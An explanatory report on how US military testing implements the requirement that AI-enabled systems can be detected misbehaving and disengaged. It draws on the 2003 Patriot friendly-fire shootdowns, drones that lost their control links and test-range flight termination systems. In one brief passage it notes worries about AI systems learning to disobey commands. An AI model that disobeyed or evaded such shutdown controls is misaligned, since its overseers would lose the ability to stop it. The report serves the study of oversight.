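# How military testing puts the requirement to disengage misbehaving AI systems into practice

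## The requirement and the offices that test for it

The governable principle is the last of five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. It commits the department to building AI systems so that unintended behaviour can be detected and a person or an automatic mechanism can stop it. The other four principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable and reliable. All five apply to combat and non-combat uses, from armed drones to software that sorts personnel files. Britain and NATO have since made similar commitments.

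The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* says the department will engineer AI to fulfil its intended functions while having the "ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and the "ability to disengage or ...".

To detect a consequence, a person or software has to compare what is happening with what the designers or commanders expected. To avoid it, one of them has to act before the damage occurs, so a monitor that only logs events for later review is not enough. Disengaging and deactivating apply once a fielded system is already misbehaving. The text defines neither word, but disengaging a system can reasonably be read as stopping what it is doing, or handing its task to a person or a backup, while the system stays on. Deactivating it would then mean switching off one function or the whole machine. The difference can be large. A pilot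 can disengage an autopilot in mid-flight, but switching off a modern fighter's flight computer would bring the aircraft down.

The principle covers any unintended behaviour, even if it hurts no one, so applying it requires a record of what was intended. The reliable principle supplies part of that record by calling for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them. A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions and actions within which it has passed its tests and been approved. Misbehaviour is fairly easy to recognise when a system leaves its envelope, but much harder to catch when the system does something foolish inside it.

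### What changed from the 2019 draft

The adopted text is a shortened version of a recommendation from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers then led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The board's *AI Principles*, from October 2019, called for systems able to detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and for "human or automated disengagement ..." of systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

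The department replaced "harm or disruption" with the broader term "consequences". The Board had already widened "harm" in a footnote to include damage to the department's own infrastructure, communications and ability to make decisions.

The adopted wording drops the word "escalatory". The Board had in mind encounters between opposing AI systems that move too fast for anyone to find a way out. It suggested military equivalents of the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit a set threshold. These could be caps on the force a system may use, the separation of cyber systems from one another, or several layers of authorisation. Escalation still counts as unintended behaviour under the adopted wording, but the wording doesn't prompt designers to look for it.

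The loss of the words "human or automated" matters most in practice. The Board had argued that people cannot supervise every system all the time, because of the scale, speed and cost involved. It wanted systems to recognise when they had left their intended domain. Some would then ask an operator for guidance, and others would halt by themselves. The 2020 text neither requires nor forbids automatic stops, and it does not specify who must be able to order a stop. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system. His explanation, as PBS reported it, also does not specify who or what would do this.

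In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, interpreted the "governable" principle as requiring that a system's operator be able to disengage it. A system that only its own monitoring software can stop would fail that requirement but pass under the Board's draft. CSET also thought the five principles were too loose to build from, because engineers writing contracts need terms that each express one idea. It proposed replacing "governable" with "safe", as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then defining the word.

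The requirement had a limit from the start, because the Board considered demanding that the department build AI systems that people can disable completely, and decided against it. It reasoned that the military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can switch off or recall after a certain point, so a stricter standard for AI could constrain the department. In the same footnote, the Board conceded that worries about AI systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" were not unreasonable. It also noted that interrupting a system that keeps learning in use can distort what the system learns, but cited research suggesting that agents that learn by trial and error can still learn to behave optimally when operators interrupt them.

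Shanahan defended the breadth of the principles as deliberate, arguing that specific restrictions would go out of date and constrain soldiers. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", and objected to the vague word "appropriate" in another of the five. "Unintended", in the disengagement principle, is nearly as vague. That principle also specifies no actor or time limit and requires no test, so almost any system that can be switched off could arguably comply. Its practical effect therefore depends on the lower-level rules that implement it.

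### Which documents bind

The Secretary of Defense adopted the principles by memorandum, and the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed them in another memorandum in May 2021, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) confirms that a secretary's memorandum can set policy outside the ordinary rule-making process. (Department of War is the name President Trump gave the Department of Defense in 2025; a formal change requires an act of Congress.) The governable principle is therefore official policy, but it states an aim without setting out a procedure for achieving it.

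The Department of Defense sets procedure through formal issuances. The highest are directives, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, in which the Secretary or Deputy Secretary sets policy, according to the department's *5025 01 Change Summary*. Below them are instructions, in which the heads of the main staff offices make policy within their own fields. Manuals only assign duties and prescribe steps for carrying out existing policy. All three bind the armed services and the other parts of the department. The services may add their own rules, as the Department of the Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2021) does for testing, with a notice on its first page that compliance is mandatory.

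Guidebooks are not on the list of formal issuances. They give advice, so a programme that ignores one has broken no rule. For operational testing, DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* lists a manual for AI-enabled autonomous systems. But for developmental testing, the document for AI-enabled systems in the *Policies and Guides Change Log* is a guidebook, dated February 2025. The log is kept by the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers. The binding rules are therefore less extensive at the stage when engineers could most cheaply redesign a stop function. A guidebook's advice can later become binding. For example, the Department of Defense (2024) issued a test-planning manual that absorbed and cancelled a 2017 guidebook.

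### Who tests what

Developmental testing checks a system for faults and against its technical requirements while engineers are still designing it. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the system under realistic conditions, usually before full fielding.

The Department of Defense's instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules for operational testing. Trained operators must use equipment representative of what the forces will receive, against realistic threats and alongside the other systems it depends on. The contractor's employees may take part only as far as they would on real missions, so the people who built the system cannot give it extra help during the test. Testing may begin with early assessments of designs and prototypes. The main test for most large programmes is the initial operational test, which comes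 before full production or, for software, before full deployment. Follow-on tests check later changes, and the instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems that evolve in service. This makes sense for a stop function, since a software update can break one that used to work.

Five offices share the work:

- The programme manager, who runs the development and purchase of a system, sets up the test team, secures the money and leaves time in the schedule to fix what testing finds. The manager works from a master plan that, according to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, states the objectives, measures and entry and exit criteria for each phase of testing.
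- Each service's operational test agency plans and carries out the operational tests, and writes a report on each.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) chooses which programmes to oversee, reviews their operational tests and reports on them independently to the Secretary. Its reach has limits: Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that its list covered just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route.
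- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees developmental testing. For the top category of programme on its list, this office approves the developmental test strategy. For others it analyses the data itself and advises the official who decides whether the programme goes ahead.
- The chief digital and AI office issues guidance and methods for testing AI, and develops common tools with DOT&E and the research office.

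Operational testers judge whether a system is effective, suitable for its users, able to survive attack and, where relevant, lethal. The instruction has no separate heading for whether anyone can stop the system. Unless a more specific manual calls for a test of the stop function, the master plan has to cover it under one of those headings, and the programme manager has considerable influence over that plan.

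The AI office is the natural advocate for the governable principle, but its position has weakened. It used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, but since August 2025 it has been under the research office. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, and *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that its website no longer named any official below the top two. According to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), GAO found that the office's responsible-AI division had filled three of ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks the department set itself in 2022 to put the principles into effect were still incomplete in April 2026.

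GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four respondents reported that no requirements for their project matched the department's responsible-AI tenets, the working goals it drew up in 2021 to apply the principles. Three were unsure whether anyone would monitor the system's outputs continuously, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These ten selected projects, out of 378 that the department had counted by February 2026, cannot show how common these problems are across the department. But the uncertainty about monitoring bears on the principle's first requirement, detection, because operators need to notice misbehaviour before they can stop it.

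### Five questions for any system

Since the principle leaves so much open, whether a particular system meets it depends on the answers to five questions:

1. What counts as misbehaviour?
2. Who or what notices it?
3. Who may stop the system?
4. What state does the system then enter?
5. How did anyone test that the stop works?

In an invented case, a drone patrolling a coast flies two kilometres past the edge of its assigned area. If the rule is to stay inside that area, the drone has misbehaved. But it may have been following a boat that its crew had told it to track. The designers may have meant tracking to override the boundary, or may never have considered the conflict, and then the crew has a few seconds to decide what "unintended" means.

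An operator might see on a map that the drone has crossed its boundary. Software at the ground station could raise an alarm, or an onboard monitor could compare the drone's position with the boundary. If the radio link has failed, only the onboard monitor can help, and it will miss the problem if it relies on the same faulty satellite signal that led the drone astray. An operator who sees the problem may still need a commander's permission to break off the patrol, while the designers may have let the monitor turn the drone around without permission.

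The drone then has to enter a fallback state, which its designers choose, and a bad choice can do more harm than the original fault. The drone could circle, fly home, land where it is or pass to manual control, all of which disengage it from the patrol. Cutting the motor deactivates the drone but drops it on whatever is below. Flying home can also be dangerous if the straight line home crosses the approach to an airfield.

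Developmental testers could feed the drone a false position, cut its link and time how long it takes to turn back. Those trials would show that the mechanism works when an engineer is waiting to use it. An operational test would give the drone to an ordinary crew on a night shift, with other aircraft to watch and no warning that anything would go wrong. Testers would record whether the crew noticed the problem, how long they took and whether they believed they were allowed to intervene.

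## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: operators with the power to override

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly jets and killed three airmen. The crews had the power to stop their weapon, seventeen years before the governable principle called for that power. In the first shooting, they saw no reason to use it. In the second, an officer lifted a hold on the launchers, apparently without realising that this would make them fire.

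### How a battery fires, and what its crew can stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for its crew. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that as the radar follows an object, computers calculate its height, speed and path, classify it and show the result as an icon on the crew's screen. The system also sends a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The computer treats a missing answer as a sign that the object is hostile.

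*Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how people control the battery's fire. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which makes it an "operator-supervised" weapon under current Pentagon policy. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Commanders can put the launchers on standby, so that the computer continues to classify and select targets but cannot fire at them.

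| Setting | If the crew does nothing | What changes the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The battery holds fire | An operator authorises the shot |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The battery fires | An operator halts the engagement |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | The battery holds fire | Someone brings a launcher to ready, and it fires at any target already selected |

Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence the computer's logic during an engagement. That logic came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where planners would accept very high risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles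 in 1991.

### The Tornado, 22 March

Two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait late that night. As the second began its descent, a nearby Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The battery crew's display showed it coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no answer and fired. The interceptor killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, before either could eject.

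The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the icon was right, waiting could have killed them. But the board found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

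Either of two IFF codes could have saved the aircraft. The battery was correctly sending queries in the encrypted code, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They therefore had little information beyond what was on their own screen.

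The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which the designers had based on the many types that exist worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. It is hard to say at what point the system misbehaved, because the software did what its designers specified and the crew followed their rules of engagement. An alarm designed to detect departures from the specification would not have gone off when the battery shot down the allied aircraft.

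### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The command centre labelled White's flight path a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile, and its crew concluded that they were the target. Each report made the other units more confident that they were tracking a missile, according to the US Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

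There was no missile, and Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first, because both could have been reporting the same false track.

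The officer directing the batteries then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its interceptors carried their own radar seekers, which searched for the non-existent missile and found White's jet.

Central Command's summary differs. In the Post's account, the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary's statement that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and broke the proper procedures for doing so. If Hawley is right, the standby stopped the battery from firing, but ending it was dangerous because one command both lifted the hold and let the computer fire. A safer design would have required a separate decision to shoot.

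White radioed that he could see two launches and tried to evade the missiles. They destroyed his plane in less than ten seconds, according to his father, who had spoken to Navy officials.

### A time budget for the override

A crew can have an override and still be too slow to use it. In a hypothetical example, an automatic battery fires 15 seconds after it classifies a track. The crew needs 8 seconds to notice that something is wrong, 5 to decide what to do and 3 to act. The crew therefore needs 16 seconds, and the missile launches one second before they can stop it. The override could still pass a technical test, because an engineer who already knows that the track is false needs only the 3 seconds to act.

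A clearer display that cut the time to notice to 4 seconds would give this crew 3 seconds to spare. In semi-automatic mode, the battery would instead wait for the crew's approval before firing, so a crew that took 16 seconds to approve a shot would not hit the friendly jet, but might also let a real missile through.

On the same invented figures, the crew that fired on the Tornado would have had 44 seconds to spare out of their minute. They lacked information more than time. In White's case, anyone trying to abort the interceptors after launch had less than ten seconds, too little for the imagined crew. Yet an Army board recommended reprimanding the directing officer for not terminating the engagement after launch, saying there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, and the short flight time supports his view.

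### What the investigators blamed

The US and British inquiries shared evidence on the Tornado but emphasised different causes. Central Command blamed the aircraft's failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board counted the IFF fault as one of eight contributory factors. Most of the others concerned Patriot: its classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, missing codes and isolation from other units. The board also criticised the routing of aircraft and the instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

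The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war. It found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defence systems did not share data the way commanders assumed they did, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war, in which crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

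With so many friendly flights, even a good classifier will raise mostly false alarms. If the computer mistook one flight in a thousand for a missile, a rate invented for illustration, it would produce 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew trained to trust every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. The actual error rate was lower, with two friendly aircraft engaged in 11 engagements, but the Army still found it unacceptable.

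According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted in *Machine Failing*, operational testing had identified the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected it or added it to operators' training. *Machine Failing* blames a development process that leaves trials with users until near the end, when changing a design is slow and expensive. This account fits the Tornado case better than White's, because interference between several radars, as in White's case, is harder to foresee. Even so, the analyst John Pike told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never trained with so many batteries so close together. A test of a single battery would not have revealed the problem.

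### Why people supervise automation badly

After the war, the general in charge of Army air defence training asked for help, describing a crew's shift as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was not surprised by the shootings. In 1992 he had drafted a review of research on people and automation, and he had warned Army developers against relying on automatic mode. The review was later published as Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). A specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that he had predicted everything that happened in the draft.

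The research Hawley draws on suggests that the 8 seconds and the 5 seconds in the example above are likely to increase in service. People who watch a machine instead of operating it notice faults later, and then need time to work out what is happening before they can act sensibly. Long spells without errors also make them check less. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army had made this more likely after 1991 by cutting the training and experience of its Patriot crews.

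*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured over-trust directly by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a military scenario, with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course that teaches soldiers mainly to trust a system could therefore leave them at the level of knowledge where people are most prone to over-rely on it. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were members of the public who faced no threat of attack.

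Giving people more control does not help much if they misunderstand what is happening. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Truman and shot one down; both crew members ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators blamed rushed training, failed equipment and poor communication, and found that the captain had "low situational awareness".

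### The case for automatic fire

The best argument for automatic mode is that some attacks leave no time for a person to deliberate, which Hawley accepts despite his criticism. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for an operator to approve each one, and a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that tried. Operators can also trust a machine too little and keep it from acting when it should.

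Patriot's record against real missiles in 2003 supports the argument. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. The board called the missile defence a substantial success, but noted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight.

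The Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, responded to White's death by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the order effectively ended Patriot's role in the war. Luckily for the coalition, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

But the need for speed against ballistic missiles does not justify the same speed against everything else. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, asked why the batteries were shooting at aircraft when no Iraqi planes were flying. He said that if Patriot could not tell planes from missiles, it needed much tighter rules of engagement. Anti-radiation missiles are a harder case because the crew is the target and has perhaps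 a minute to respond. Even then, narrower criteria for identifying such missiles and working links to other units would have helped the Tornado without slowing the response to a real missile.

### What changed afterwards

The Army told MIT Technology Review that it was changing Patriot's hardware, software and tactics, but gave few details. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the Ministry of Defence was carrying out these recommendations.

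According to Hawley, the Army's most important change was accepting that the system can be wrong. The Army also added oversight of decisions to fire, and in 2017 the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot. Trainers introduced scenarios like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But they did not lengthen the courses much, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

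Soldiers kept testing new versions of the software, including in a user test that ran from May 2012 to January 2013, according to DOT&E. Hawley reported in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script and crews met situations they had not trained for. A predictable test can hide this weakness. *Machine Failing* recounts that in trials of the Navy's Aegis air defence system in the 1980s, crews could tell a test attack was coming when aircraft left the area. A crew warned this way has already completed the noticing step, which took half of the 16 seconds in the invented time budget.

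## Drones that lost contact and the termination systems of test ranges

Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, who sat at the controls of their own battery, a drone's crew may be on another continent and can stop the aircraft only by radio. If the radio link fails, the crew can't override the aircraft, and what it does next depends on instructions loaded before take-off. Military test ranges can also require a separate system whose only function is to end the flight.

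### What a drone does when its link fails

Engineers call the preloaded instructions lost-link logic. The aircraft follows them until the link returns or the flight ends safely, according to George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*. *System Considerations*, part of a Navy training manual, requires every unmanned aircraft to have some means of automatic recovery, so that its movements stay predictable. The details vary between manufacturers and operators, but a typical sequence has four steps:

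1. The aircraft stops receiving valid signals and starts a timer. Brief dropouts are common, so it holds its course or circles until the timer runs out.
2. It tries to reconnect, for example by climbing or by switching to another antenna. The crew meanwhile tries another transmitter or ground station.
3. If that fails, it flies a route that the crew loaded in advance, often to a point where it can circle within reach of a ground station.
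4. If the link has still not returned when fuel runs low or a second timer expires, it lands by itself. An aircraft that cannot do so ditches in a place the crew chose beforehand.

With a short timer, a drone would break off missions because of trivial interference, but with a long one it could cross a boundary before the timer runs out. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 500 metres in 10 seconds and 3 kilometres in 60. The crew also has to update the route as other air traffic changes.

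### The Fire Scout, 2 August 2010

Operators lost the link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a Navy unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland, according to FlightGlobal (2010). A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should have made the helicopter return to the airfield immediately and land.

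Instead it flew about 23 miles north-north-west, into restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* put it about 40 miles from the city. Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010) gives the duration as about 20 minutes, while Defense One's *Drone helicopter violates DC airspace* (2010) gives it as more than half an hour.

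The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on a Navy captain's statement to Aviation Week, adds that a user's action contributed. The operators restored the link by switching to another ground control station, then ordered the helicopter to land. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says nobody reported a conflict with crewed aircraft. Switching stations would not have helped if the fault had been in the helicopter's own receiver.

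The Navy restricted Fire Scout flights and wrote a software fix. It also pointed out that the fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006. Those hours are weak evidence about the lost-link program, which mattered only when a link failed.

### The Reaper, 13 September 2009

The previous year, the Air Force had used a missile to stop a drone that its crew could not control. The MQ-9 Reaper, which can carry weapons, was on a combat mission over Afghanistan when its operators lost "positive control". Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains this as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The Reaper stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace.

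The US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* says that one of its crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring the drone down in a remote area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds details from a New York Times report on leaked Pentagon documents. Controllers tried repeatedly to regain the link as the Reaper approached Tajikistan. As a last resort, an F-15E fighter took off from Bagram Airfield and fired a missile that knocked out the drone's engine. A controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the Reaper into a mountainside. The Air Force knew of no civilian injuries or damage.

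Lost-link logic should normally have sent the Reaper to a holding point or back towards a base. Neither account explains why it kept going, how long it was out of control or who ordered the shot. The Air Force said at the time that it did not know the cause.

The fighter served as an improvised termination system. It did not depend on the Reaper's radios or software, and people decided when to use it. But it worked only because a fighter could catch the drone before it reached the border. That will not always be possible. For example, a 2017 US Air Force *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* concerns a Predator drone that lost its link in the Middle East region and that nobody ever found.

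### Choosing a fallback state

Returning to base was a sensible plan for the Fire Scout, which was on a test flight near its airfield. For the Reaper, not crossing the border mattered more than returning to base. Over a battlefield, a drone that circles in one place for an hour is an easy target, and one that flies straight home may show an enemy where its base is.

The right choice can also change within seconds, as it did for another Reaper at Kanoya Air Base in Japan in August 2023. According to the US Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on that crash, the drone touched down normally and the pilot moved the throttle to idle. Three seconds later the link failed. As its designers intended, the lost-link logic for landings set full power and began a go-around, meaning that the aircraft took off again to get clear of the ground.

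The link returned six seconds after the Reaper left the runway, and control passed automatically back to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle. The engine dropped to idle and the aircraft stalled. The pilot pushed the throttle forward 11 seconds after the link returned, but also pulled the nose up too steeply, which made the stall worse. The drone hit the runway four seconds later. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost an aircraft worth $21.5 million.

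The board named two causes, the loss of the link and the crew's failure to carry out the go-around procedure. Standard practice was to move the throttle to match the automatic setting, or to switch off the ground transmitter so that the autopilot kept control. The crew had 15 seconds to do either before the link came back. They did not realise that the lost-link logic had taken over, although an alarm had sounded and the display had changed.

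That procedure suggests that the Air Force already knew the handover was hazardous. A safer design might have left the autopilot flying until the pilot deliberately took over. Designers therefore have to plan how a system leaves a fallback state as well as how it enters one.

Civil aviation has begun to standardise lost-link procedures. According to Unmanned Airspace, the standard DO-400 covers these procedures for every phase of flight, from taxiing to the landing roll, and recommends ways to verify them.

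### A separate way to end the flight

A flight termination system ends a flight on command even if the vehicle's other systems have failed. It may break open a missile's rocket motor, or move a drone's control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide. The main US military test ranges share the rules in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), or RCC 319, which applies whenever a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs such a system.

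The termination system has its own power source, and its command runs directly from its radio receiver to the devices that arm it. No failure elsewhere on the vehicle may prevent it from working. A drone with an autopilot also needs a termination command on its ordinary control link, and that command must not be able to override the independent system. A fault like the Fire Scout's should not disable the independent system, because it does not need the software that flies the aircraft home.

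Termination is the most complete form of deactivation and cannot be reversed. It is much cruder than having a monitor take control from faulty software and keep the aircraft flying.

The range safety officer decides when to use the termination system. Agte, Santos and Marzolf explain in *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (2025) that this officer must end a flight when the vehicle is about to cross a boundary. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) call for safety limits and a monitoring plan to be in place before the test begins, and for monitors with the power to stop it. These criteria are advisory, though each range can write them into its own rules.

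Under RCC 319, the range's staff operate the termination consoles, and the programme flying the vehicle may not trigger the system without their approval. The person who ends a test therefore works for the range, not for the programme, whose staff most want the test to continue.

The range safety officer also has an easier judgement to make than the Patriot crews, who had to work out what an object was. The officer needs to know only where the vehicle is heading, and can act without understanding why it is going there.

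The drone criteria list loss of the control link and undirected flight as separate emergencies. The Fire Scout had both, losing its link and then failing to follow its lost-link routine. Before a test, ranges should also verify that any "fly home" routine keeps the drone inside its assigned airspace.

Termination takes time even when the officer decides promptly. RCC 319 notes that most ranges accept a delay of up to a quarter of a second between the command and the termination. If, for illustration, the tracking display lags by one second and the officer takes three seconds to react, a vehicle moving at 100 metres per second travels 425 metres before termination begins, including the quarter-second delay, and its wreckage travels further. The officer's limit therefore has to lie well inside the boundary it protects.

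### How many tests would prove that it works?

RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, or 99.9%, at 95% confidence. To see what it would take to demonstrate this by testing alone, suppose that a system works with probability R each time and that the tests are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then Rⁿ. Testers want a run so long that a system no better than R would be unlikely to complete it. If C is the confidence level, that chance must be no more than 1 − C:

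Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 99.9% reliability at 95% confidence, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2. Testers would therefore need 2,995 successes without a failure.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Successes needed, with no failures, at 95% confidence |
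|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 97% | 99 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

A single failure would raise the last figure to about 4,740 tests. The 95% means that a system below the required reliability would pass the trial no more than 5% of the time, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being reliable enough.

By the same arithmetic, the Fire Scout's 1,000 flight hours could prove little. A hypothetical record of 100 lost links in those hours, with a correct recovery every time, would have supported a reliability of only about 97%.

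No programme could afford to destroy 2,995 missiles to test one safety device, so RCC 319 treats the requirement as met if the programme follows the standard's rules on design, component testing and pre-flight checks of the whole system. Testers can put a receiver or battery through far more on a bench than in flight. For electronic parts that will fly once, the standard calls for at least eight cycles of heating and cooling on the units meant for flight. Sample units go through 24 cycles over a wider temperature range to show that the design has a margin. Engineers also feed simulated failures into the circuits that should respond to them.

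Redundancy further reduces the testing needed. If two channels each work 97% of the time and fail independently, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, of cases. The pair is then 99.91% reliable, although demonstrating 97% reliability for one channel takes only 99 successes.

This result depends heavily on the channels being independent. If one shared fault disabled both channels in 0.1% of cases, the pair's reliability would fall to about 99.8%, below the requirement. RCC 319 therefore calls for separate power sources, cables and connectors and, where possible, for mounting the two sets of parts apart and facing different ways.

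Software is harder to protect by duplication, because two copies of one program contain the same mistakes. Repeating a test thousands of times under identical conditions would not help much, since a program that passes once will usually pass again. The standard requires independent reviewers to verify the software. It also requires engineers to consider how a hardware fault, such as a single corrupted bit of memory, could cause a software error.

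The 99.9% figure is therefore largely an inference from sound engineering practice, and few if any programmes could confirm it by testing it directly. It covers only the equipment, not how quickly the officer reacts.

### Why termination equipment stays on the range

According to Agte and colleagues, missiles carry termination systems for test events. A production team still builds these systems for the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile that went out of production in the early 2000s. A HARM on a test range can therefore carry a stop function that it would normally lack in combat.

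One reason to leave out the termination system in wartime is that an enemy could try to use it. Anyone who learned how to send a valid termination command could destroy the aircraft. Encryption makes a forged command much harder to send, but does not prevent jamming. A jammer can bring down an aircraft that ends its flight whenever it loses the signal, or block the termination command to one that keeps flying. On a range, staff can schedule and monitor the use of radio frequencies, which limits both problems.

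Ordinary ground links also become unreliable beyond roughly 40 to 60 kilometres. Agte and colleagues want military programmes to adopt onboard termination units, which NASA and the US Space Force already use for space launches. Such a unit works out its position from satellite navigation and motion sensors, compares it with boundaries that planners loaded before the flight, and ends the flight if the vehicle crosses them. It needs no radio command, which an enemy could forge or jam. But nobody on the ground can overrule a mistaken termination, and an enemy might still try to deceive the unit with false navigation signals.

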